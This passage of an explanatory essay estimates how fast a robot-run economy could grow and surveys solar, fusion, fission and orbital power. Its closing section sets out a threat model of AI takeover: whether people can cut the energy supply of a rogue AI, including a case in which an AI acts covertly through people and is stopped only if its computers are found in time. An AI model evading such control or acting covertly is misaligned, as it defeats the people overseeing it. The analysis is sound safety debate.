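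The initial figure of a year comes from two rough estimates. The first is that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need two years to make as much equipment as they own, or about one year if AI managed them better. The second is that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories in a hurry raises this to about a year. The estimate of days or weeks is based on a comparison with animals. Fruit-fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

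Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note, expect energy to set the final limit on the number of robots. They put that limit at 100 trillion, assuming that 5% of the sunlight hitting the Earth powers robots that use 100 W each. Solar panels on land could not supply that much power. Covering all the world's land with the panels described below would yield only about 6,000 TW, enough for 12 trillion robots at 500 W each. Both limits are so far above the current number of robots that they are of little use for predicting the next few decades, when the speed of growth matters more.

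### How fast an economy without workers could grow

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that speed from government data in a series of essays in 2026. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises the results. The data include input-output tables, which list what each American industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining an aluminium smelter uses. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

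Binder removes the workers from these tables and adds the robots and data centres needed to replace them. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

If all the industries grow at the same rate, g, the new equipment needed each year is g times the equipment they already have. The maximum growth rate is the largest g at which every industry can supply what the others need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

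A single workshop shows how this works. It owns $1 million of machines and makes $1.2 million of machines a year. Materials and repairs take $300,000 of that, which leaves $900,000 of new machines, so g is 0.9 a year. As the new machines also make machines, growth compounds, and

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ g

which here is about nine months.

Binder finds that the automated economy could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. They have little reason to reinvest more, since there would be no workers for the extra factories.

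A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would slow only a little.

Electricity has a bigger effect, especially at the start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the same series, models the change from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while utilities grow the slowest of the key industries because electricity is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment.

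| Output of utilities | Today's working hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new plants take no time to build. If construction takes six months on average and half of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if factories run day and night, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

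Robots use little of this new electricity. The model has about 20 million robots after four years, and at Binder's figure of 1 kW each, they draw 20 GW. American power plants generate about 500 GW on average, so doubling their output adds 25 times what the robots need. The rest goes to mines, smelters, factories and everything else in the economy.

Binder also asks how much faster the economy could grow by changing its methods without inventing anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* removes offices and other things companies need only for human workers, and brings back some older methods. For example, a steel mill in 1947 used more workers but less machinery than a modern one, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. With such changes, the central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

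### Why energy payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, each panel pays for a tenth of a new one every day. The number of panels then grows by a tenth a day and doubles in about a week. In general,

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

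Growth cannot be faster than this limit, even if labour, factories and materials are free. It will usually be slower, because people and factories use some of the energy for other things. If only half the energy goes into new panels, doubling takes twice as long.

Today's silicon panels have a payback time of about a year. Binder's model gives 1.57 years for a whole solar electricity industry, because it also counts the factories and other equipment. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The next table gives the maximum growth rate for the whole economy, assuming robots do the work, factories run day and night, and there are no offices.

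| Energy supply | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current technology, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Current technology, if energy were free | About 1.5 | 5.5 months |
| All-electric, with today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

Energy is the tightest limit on growth in the model, but removing that limit would shorten the doubling time by only about a month and a half. Growth would then be limited by the time steel mills and machine tools take to reproduce themselves.

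Fossil fuels allow faster growth than solar because gas wells and power plants take only weeks to produce as much energy as was used to build them. But Binder calculates that building an economy five times today's size with current methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate.

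### A solar farm designed to copy itself

Binder then works out how short the payback time could become. Solar is the remaining option because nuclear plants take so long to build, and fusion would probably be worse.

Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. The main way to save energy is to use less material, since the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum.

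Binder's panel is a sheet of plastic film that robots unroll over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. It catches sunlight with two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of panel takes about 4 megajoules of energy.

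A sunny place receives an average of 200 W/m² of sunlight over day and night. The panel converts 25% of this to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dirt, heat and wiring, so it delivers 40 W/m². It takes 1.2 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, or 1.7 days including the copper cables and a converter to raise the voltage.

A useful system also has to work at night and send its power to where people need it. For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They lose almost half the energy put into them but need little except ore, which is nearly free. An aluminium line on steel towers carries the power 1,000 km.

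| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, with extra to charge the batteries | 0.154 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of line | 0.572 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries for about 12 hours | 0.174 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The line and other electrical equipment take more than three times as much energy as the panels. If the factories stood beside the solar farm, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days.

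An energy payback time of 10.4 days allows a growth rate of 35 per year, or a doubling every week. Two corrections slow this growth. The first is for construction delay. Work such as smelting the copper and installing the batteries uses energy an average of 2.4 days before the farm starts producing, which lengthens the doubling time to nearly nine days.

The other correction is for the factories. An aluminium smelting cell embodies 2.6 million megajoules, and in a year it makes metal that embodies 62 million. Over a long life, the energy in the cell itself would hardly count. But in an economy that grows at a rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so it has had little time to earn back its own energy. Faster growth makes the equipment younger and the effective payback time longer. For this system,

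payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most 1 ÷ payback time, the two equations together give a maximum g of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system alone | 35 | 7 days |
| The system and its delays | 29 | 9 days |
| The system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
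| The system, its factories and all their delays | 16 | 16 days |

Even if transport between plants delayed materials by 12 days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time would still be under about a month. Using factories as heavy and expensive as today's would have a similar effect, raising the doubling time from 13 days to 32.

### What the two-week figure assumes

The calculation assumes that robots are never in short supply and work day and night. AI models still struggle to load a dishwasher, so robots that can build a smelter without help may not exist for some time.

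Nobody makes perovskite panels of this kind on a large scale yet, and the film would have to keep out moisture for a year. Researchers have tested the iron-air battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would cut the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, which would hardly matter.

Many of the inputs are also rough. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate how light each factory could be and how long it would take to build. The payback time depends on dozens of such figures, so an error in any one would probably not change it much, but it would change substantially if all of them were too optimistic.

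Doubling every two weeks could not last long on Earth either. The world now uses about 18 TW of power in all forms. Supplying that from Binder's system would take about 680,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Texas. At 16 days per doubling, the panels would cover all of Earth's land after less than eight more doublings, or about four months.

Some materials would run out sooner. At around 100 TW, the panels would have used up the known reserves of caesium and iodine. Companies could extract iodine from seawater, and perovskites without caesium may also work. Tin would become a problem at around 1,000 TW.

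### What might limit growth before energy does

If energy were free and everything else stayed the same, the model economy would still take 5.5 months to double, even if its solar industry could double in two weeks. To speed up growth further, engineers would also have to redesign steel mills, machine tools and robots so they can be copied quickly.

Binder thinks mines and smelters would keep up, but is less sure about chips, vehicles and robots, which need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. Some readers of the series expect chips to be the main obstacle. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build far more chip factories than are built now. But the input-output tables group chips with other products, and Binder has not studied chips in detail.

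Spending more money doesn't always increase supply quickly. China has plenty of money and power but still can't make enough memory for its AI chips. Robot makers face a milder version of this problem. Reducers run short at half a million humanoids a year, while there could be enough batteries for hundreds of millions.

Work that robots can't do might also limit growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. That assumes they could learn those tasks. If only a few thousand engineers could do one of them, the shortage would come much sooner.

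Vasco Grilo makes a broader objection in a 2026 forum post, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the maximum growth rate describes an economy that puts nearly everything it makes into growing, and people might not choose to run one that way. Binder expects competition to push countries in that direction, since a country that held back would soon have far less industry than one that didn't.

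### How much permission could slow it

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts it could stop one. If an American state or a whole country banned the robots, companies would build in another that wanted the profits. Voters already reject most data-centre projects that reach a local ballot, and data centres take up far less land than a solar farm the size of Texas.

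Refusals that only cause delay could still have a large effect. The faster growth estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leave out regulatory delays entirely. The same essay explains why delays cost more as growth speeds up. While a finished plant waits, an economy that doubles every few weeks could have doubled several times. If every new power source has to wait before it can start,

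growth rate = e^(−growth rate × wait) ÷ payback time

The table applies this formula to Binder's solar system and to today's panels. It ignores the factories and all other delays. The longest wait in the table matches the wait in the American grid queue.

| Wait before a finished solar farm can start | Doubling time, 10.4-day payback | Doubling time, one-year payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 8 months |
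| One month | 20 days | 9 months |
| Six months | 2 months | 12 months |
| One year | 3 months | 15 months |
| 55 months | 10 months | 30 months |

Binder's system doubles 35 times as fast as today's panels if new power plants face no wait, but only three times as fast if they must wait 55 months. A government could therefore slow such an economy by delaying new power plants, as long as it could enforce the delay and other countries did the same.

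## What fusion, fission and orbital solar power would change

Fusion, new fission reactors and solar panels in orbit could all supply steady power day and night. Each would have to be available soon enough and cheap enough to compete with the gas engines and solar farms that companies can already buy.

### How fusion works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy, about 94 million kWh per kilogram of fuel, or seven million times as much as petrol. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. Machines called tokamaks hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic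 field. Other machines use lasers to crush a tiny fuel pellet so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

Physicists describe a machine's performance by its energy gain:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ heating energy put into the plasma

A fusion plant needs a Q well above 1 to produce net electricity, because its heaters waste some of the power they draw and its turbines turn only part of the heat into electricity. Suppose a plant puts 50 MW of heat into its plasma, its heaters are 50% efficient and its turbines are 40% efficient. The heaters would draw 100 MW of electricity, and the turbines would need 250 MW of heat to generate it.

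| Q | Electricity generated | Electricity used by the heaters | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 MW | 100 MW | −60 MW |
| 4 | 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| 10 | 220 MW | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| 25 | 520 MW | 100 MW | 420 MW |

The magnets, refrigerators and pumps need power too. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, aims for a Q of 10, producing 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. But it may need another 300 MW of electricity to operate, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). That is more than the 220 MW of electricity its heat could generate. ITER is an experiment, so it will have no turbines.

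Fusion plants are large because a plasma makes heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so a bigger plasma stays hot longer. Stronger magnets can partly make up for a smaller plasma. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC, a test machine that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building, has a top field of 12.2 teslas, compared with 5.3 for ITER. At the same pressure ratio, SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre.

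But whatever magnets a fusion reactor uses, it needs roughly a metre of material around the plasma to stop the neutrons and shield the magnets. In a power plant, this layer must also make tritium from lithium. A plant that produced 1 GW of fusion heat all year would burn about 55 kg of tritium, and the world's civilian stock is only about 25 to 30 kg. Nobody has yet run a full-scale version of this layer.

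### Where the fusion projects stand

No fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its facility uses (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth*, 2026). Even so, investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026.

| Project | Measured or built so far | Target |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, United States | 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light (April 2025) | Research only |
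| CFS, United States | 13 main magnets tested by August 2026 | SPARC: Q above 10. ARC, a power plant: 400 MW in the early 2030s |
| Helion, United States | Plasma at 150 million °C (February 2026) | First operations in 2028, 50 MW by the end of 2030 |
| ITER, France | Seven of nine main sections in place (November 2026) | First fusion experiments in 2035 |
| EAST, China | Hot plasma held for 1,066 seconds (January 2025) | Research only |
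| BEST, China | Under construction | Completion in 2027, some electricity by about 2030 |

The National Ignition Facility is the only machine to have reached a Q above 1. Its lasers draw about 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, so the 8.6 MJ released by fusion was less than 3% of the energy used. A power station on this principle would need far more efficient lasers and would have to fire several times a second, all day.

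CFS has the most conventional plan of the private companies. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in August that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", first with a simple plasma and then with stronger pulses. Outside experts doubted the magnets most, and those tested so far perform almost identically. The company's physicists also have two routes to a Q above 1, either the full magnetic field with a calmer plasma or a weaker field with a plasma that holds its heat better. This is a good reason to expect SPARC to work as an experiment, but it is weaker evidence that ARC can run for months at a time and make its own tritium.

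Helion's approach is riskier. Its machine slams two rings of plasma together and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the plant needs no steam turbine. If the machine recovers a fraction r of all the energy in the plasma, it breaks even when

Q = 1/r − 1

Helion would need a Q of about 0.05 to break even at 95% recovery, and 0.43 at 70%. It therefore needs much less fusion than a tokamak does, provided it can recover nearly all the energy it puts in.

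Two physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris, Helion's current prototype, probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably won't stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, as the design requires. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Measuring net electricity would settle much of this, but Helion has changed its stated goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any amount of electricity would satisfy.

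Helion's dates have slipped as well. The company first expected Polaris to show net electricity as soon as 2024. Orion, its first power plant, was due to produce electricity by 2028, but the target for full power is now the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Orion also needs special high-voltage semiconductor switches, and Helion wants Congress to support their manufacture.

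ITER is the slowest of these projects. Construction began in 2010, with the first plasma planned for 2018, and the reactor is still being assembled. Assembly is going well, though. Workers lowered the seventh of nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the project's cost as €22 billion.

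Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy 50 MW of fusion power from Helion, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 MW from ARC, half of that plant's output. The two deals total 250 MW, about a seventh of Colossus 2's peak demand. Microsoft's contract requires Helion's Orion plant to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028, but a Helion executive's description of the contract leaves it unclear whether the plant must supply any electricity by then.

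### What working fusion would change

The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said at the groundbreaking for another start-up's test site in August that if fusion eventually produced most of America's electricity, "it solves all the problems" created by AI's demand for energy. American power plants generate about 500 GW on average, so supplying half of that would take more than 600 plants the size of ARC. Even at 20 plants a year, building them would take about 30 years.

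Fusion looks less useful over the next few years. American AI data centres may need more than 17 GW of extra power every year until 2030. Meeting that demand would take 43 new ARC fusion plants a year, and the first won't open until the early 2030s.

A fusion plant also needs many of the things that delay other power plants. ARC will need a steam turbine, transformers and a grid connection. August (2026) reported in June, in *Less Than 10 Years?*, that CFS had already applied to connect it. If ARC waited the American median of 55 months from June 2026, it would connect in January 2031.

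Fusion plants may be easier to license than fission plants. American law treats a fusion plant more like a particle accelerator than a nuclear reactor, according to *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* (Paleja, 2026). In June 2026, Washington State's health department gave the Orion fusion plant the radiation licences it needed, while the plant's design was still unproven.

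The price of fusion power will depend mostly on the cost of the plant, because the fuel costs very little. Nobody knows yet what a plant will cost. At $10,000 per kilowatt, repaid over 30 years at 7% interest, construction would add $108 to the price of each megawatt-hour if the plant ran 85% of the time. At $5,000 per kilowatt, it would add $54.

An AI company could pay the higher price, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Heavy industry is more sensitive to electricity prices. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kWh, which costs $1.51 at $108 per MWh, or about half of the roughly $3 the metal sells for. Expensive fusion might therefore be useful only to AI. If fusion were cheap, it could help smelters and chemical plants more than it helps AI.

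Fusion would barely extend a robot's running time, since the robot would still carry the same battery. Even if fusion made electricity free, the owner of a humanoid that averages 500 W would save about $1.20 a day. Fusion plants could also make synthetic petrol from water and carbon dioxide. This process stores roughly half of the electrical energy in the fuel, and a robot's small generator turns 15% of that back into electricity, so the robot gets about 7.5% of what the plant generated. The robot would run as long on this fuel as on ordinary petrol, with the same noise and fumes.

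Delay matters even more in an economy where robots build more robots, and Binder expects fusion to face worse construction delays than solar. Suppose a fusion plant needed only 10.4 days to generate as much energy as its construction used, the same as his solar power system, but the builders had to use that energy an average of three years before the plant started. By his growth formula, the fastest possible doubling time would rise from a week to seven months. Robots could shorten the construction, but each new fusion plant would also need a starting supply of tritium from older ones.

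### Restarted and new fission reactors

Fission splits heavy nuclei, usually uranium, and has supplied commercial electricity since the 1950s. The physics and most of the engineering are settled, so it is limited mainly by cost, construction time and permitting.

| Type | Output of each | Cost per kilowatt | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted American reactor | 600–835 MW | About $1,900 at Three Mile Island | 3–4 years planned |
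| New large reactor in the United States | 1,100 MW | About $16,000 at Vogtle | 10–11 years |
| New large reactor in China | 1,000–1,200 MW | Roughly $2,500–3,000 | 5–6 years |
| Small modular reactor | Up to 300 MW | About $12,500 for Ontario's first four | About 5 years planned |
| Microreactor | 1–20 MW | Unknown | Months on site, if factories can make them |

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest option because the building, cooling water and power lines are already there. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, planned to spend $1.6 billion to restart it in 2027. Google made a similar deal for the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, which has a target restart date of early 2029. In August 2025, the owner of a third reactor, Palisades in Michigan, got permission to load fuel, but it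 missed its goal of restarting by the end of that year.

The three reactors have a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, which would cover about seven weeks of growth in American AI demand. Few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart. Some AI companies also buy power from operating reactors, as Meta did in 2025 with a 1.1 GW plant in Illinois. These purchases can stop a plant from closing, but they don't add electricity to the grid.

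The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Per gigawatt, that is less than half the cost of Colossus 2, and reactors can run for 60 years or more. An AI company could afford one, but chips bought at the start of construction would be obsolete long before the reactor was ready. China, with experienced crews and a steady series of orders, builds similar reactors in half the time at a fraction of the cost, so America's delays are not due to physical limits.

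Developers of small modular reactors hope to avoid these delays by making most of the parts in factories. A smaller reactor needs nearly as many systems and staff as a large one, so each kilowatt costs more unless factories make many copies. In 2025, Ontario approved construction of the first of four BWRX-300 reactors. The four have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW and a budget of C$20.9 billion, and the first is planned for 2030. American regulators issued their first construction permit for the same design in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News.

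Google has agreed to buy up to 500 MW from small reactors by 2035, Amazon is backing a plan for 5 GW by 2039, and Meta announced deals in January 2026 for up to 6.6 GW of new and existing nuclear power by 2035. These plans could matter greatly in the late 2030s, but even if all succeed, together they would supply less than an eighth of the 100 GW that American AI may need by 2030.

A microreactor is small enough to travel by truck or ship, and some designs should run for eight years or more on one load of fuel. A 1 GW data centre would need 200 of them at 5 MW each. Microreactors make more sense for mines, military bases and other places where diesel is expensive to deliver. In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, estimated that the first microreactors would produce electricity at 14 to 41 cents per kilowatt-hour. By July 2026 the American company Oklo had clearance to start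 up a reactor, but only a test reactor.

For robots, a microreactor would work best as a charging station that they would have to return to. A 5 MW reactor could keep 10,000 humanoids working, at an average of 500 W each, for years without a fuel delivery.

### Data centres in orbit

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 W/m², almost seven times the day-and-night average in a sunny place on the ground. A satellite that orbits along the line between day and night can stay in sunlight nearly all the time. A 1 GW data centre there would need little more than 1 GW of solar panels and almost no batteries, compared with 4.8 GW of panels and 14 GWh of batteries on the ground. It would need launch licences and permission to use radio frequencies, but no grid connection or approval from local residents.

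The disadvantage of orbital solar power is that the hardware has to be launched. A current Starlink communications satellite weighs roughly 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power. At that ratio, satellites generating 1 GW would weigh about 20,000 tonnes.

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching 1 GW |
|---|---|
| $3,000, roughly today's | $60 billion |
| $1,000 | $20 billion |
| $200 | $4 billion |

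At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellites would cost a little less than the $5 billion gas plant for a gigawatt site on the ground. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s if SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket succeeds and flies often. Launching 1 GW of satellites would still take 200 flights at 100 tonnes each, more than the 165 or so Falcon flights SpaceX made in all of 2025.

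People often object that a data centre in space would overheat. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate its heat as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides,

heat radiated = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ × area

where ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴ and T is the panel's absolute temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, each square metre of panel radiates

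2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 827 W

| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per square metre | Area for 1 MW | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 827 W | 1,210 m² | 1.2 km² |
| 57 °C | 1,210 W | 826 m² | 0.8 km² |
| 77 °C | 1,530 W | 653 m² | 0.7 km² |

Infrared light from the Earth would warm the radiator panels, so they would need perhaps 10 to 20% more area, even if they stayed edge-on to the Sun. Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow from them to the radiators.

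These areas are large but not prohibitive. Solar panels that are 25% efficient would need about 2,900 m² per megawatt, more than twice the area of the radiators, so cooling is a problem of weight and engineering. The International Space Station's main radiators can shed about 70 kW, roughly half the heat from a single rack of modern AI chips. A megawatt satellite would need about 14 times as much cooling as the station, and its pumps and pipes would have to work for years despite being hit by tiny meteoroids.

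Failed chips would also be hard to replace in orbit. Radiation can damage electronics, although Google's AI chips withstood more than their expected five-year dose in a proton-beam test. Large training runs would be harder than answering users' questions, because hundreds of satellites would have to exchange data by laser while flying close together.

Companies have begun testing computing in orbit on a small scale. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, which later ran a small language model. The company eventually plans to build a 5 GW data centre with a solar array four kilometres on each side. The array would cover 16 km², close to the nearly 15 km² of panels that 5 GW would need. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In May 2025 a Chinese group launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing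 network.

SpaceX has by far the largest plan for data centres in orbit. In January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The next month Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, which looks much too early at current launch prices. Even free power in orbit would save only about 8% of a data centre's cost, the share spent on electricity, and satellites would still need the same expensive chips. The better argument for orbit is that companies might expand faster there once permits, land and grid connections run short on Earth.

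### The waste-heat ceiling

Fusion fuel could last for millions of years, since seawater contains vast amounts of deuterium and lithium. But nearly all the energy fusion releases would end up as heat, which limits how much fusion power people can use on Earth.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If machines added 1% to that, or 1,200 TW, the planet would warm until it radiated 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of 1%:

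warming ≈ 288 K × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.7 K

where 288 K is the average temperature of the Earth's surface. This is the warming before feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat, and such effects might double or triple the final figure.

People use about 18 TW, and the direct heat from this warms the planet by only about 0.01 K. The carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms it far more, roughly as much as 1,200 TW of added heat would. Replacing fossil fuels with fusion would therefore reduce warming until energy use grew 67-fold, to about 1,200 TW. That would take about 185 years at 2.3% growth a year, but only six years if energy use doubled annually.

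Fusion and fission both add heat because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A plant with 40% efficiency releases 2.5 W of heat for every watt of electricity it generates, including the heat from whatever uses the electricity. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it reflects less sunlight than the ground would have.

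The next table assumes average sunlight of 200 W/m² and panels that reflect 10% of it and deliver 40 W/m² of electricity.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion or fission with a steam turbine | 2.5 W |
| Solar panels on pale desert that reflects 35% of sunlight | 1.25 W |
| Solar panels on dark ground that reflects 15% | 0.25 W |
| Solar panels in orbit, powering computers in orbit | Almost none |

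Solar power on dark ground adds a tenth as much heat as fusion, and on pale desert it adds half as much. A fusion plant that converted energy directly, as Helion plans, would add less heat than one with a steam turbine, but it would still add at least 1 W of heat per watt of electricity used on Earth.

The 1,200 TW limit is flexible because it depends on how much warming people would accept. Physics determines only how much the planet warms for each terawatt. Steam turbines would turn 1,200 TW of fusion heat into 480 TW of electricity, enough to run nearly a trillion humanoid robots at 500 W each.

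## The argument that energy keeps dangerous machines in check

Fusion plants and solar farms could power far more machines than anyone has built, but people would own these power sources and could switch them off. Some writers conclude that this control keeps dangerous machines in check.

### The case for relying on human control

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 essay in Understanding AI, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a strong version of this argument. He finds it plausible that AI will match or exceed human thinking, but doubts that this alone would let it take over the world, because it would also need workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them.

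His main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb, but he couldn't build one alone. The work took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use the bomb. An AI that thought of a new weapon would need the same kind of help.

A dangerous AI would also need people to keep it running. Large staffs constantly repair the electricity and internet services that look automatic to customers. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. Few if any robots could fix an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failed server, and the robots would need people to repair them too.

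Lee's argument covers all physical resources, and energy is the one a computer can least do without. Applied to energy, it has four steps:

1. To cause great harm, a system has to act on the physical world.
2. Acting takes energy, and so does the computing behind it.
3. People own, run and repair the energy supply.
4. People can therefore withhold the energy before the harm is done.

Even a very efficient superintelligence would run on electricity from plants that people operate and lines that people repair, so this argument doesn't depend on the claim that one would need too much power to exist.

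Lee doesn't think human control will last without deliberate effort. He wants operators to keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, and militaries to keep people in charge of drones. He also wants governments to think carefully before they let self-driving cars and humanoid robots spread.

### Four cases

How well the argument works depends largely on timing. Withholding energy prevents harm only if

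time to notice + time to decide and act + time the machine can run on stored energy < time the harm takes

The table applies this to four cases, with rough energy figures.

| Case | Energy need | Limit that binds | Effect of withholding energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One humanoid robot | About 500 W, from a 2 kWh battery | People nearby who can restrain it, then the battery | Ends a long incident within hours, but doesn't stop a brief one |
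| A million small drones, one flight each | 100 MWh in total | Factories, supply lines and operators | At most a delay |
| An AI acting through people and existing equipment | 1 MW for 1,000 agents | Money, trust and the risk of discovery | Stops it only if people find the right computers in time |
| An automated industry with its own power | 20 GW for 20 million robots, and hundreds of gigawatts for factories | Construction time and permission | Delays it while people control the supply, but can't stop it afterwards |

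### One robot

A 50 kg humanoid that averages 400 W on a 2 kWh battery stops within five hours if nobody lets it recharge, but it could hurt someone in a few seconds. A 70 kg robot that loses its balance can hit a person with about 550 joules, or 0.15 Wh. A full 2 kWh battery stores about fifty times the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car moving at 50 km/h.

The robot therefore has plenty of energy for a single violent act. The main reason a lone robot is unlikely to do large-scale harm is that people can lock a door, push it over or call for help. The battery matters more in a long stand-off, because a robot that can't reach a charger has to stop before the people outside do.

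### Short flights and large harm in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on large numbers of cheap machines. Small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour, yet drones now do most of the damage. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian drones had hit more than 800,000 targets since January and were causing over 90% of Russian losses. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a similar figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister.

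*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from Ukraine's military news agency ArmyInform, attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to attack drones between January and late October. h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) gives monthly counts of soldiers killed or wounded, ranging from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has video of every case, but Ukraine is a party to the war. Its count also covers all attack drones, including larger ones that fly much further.

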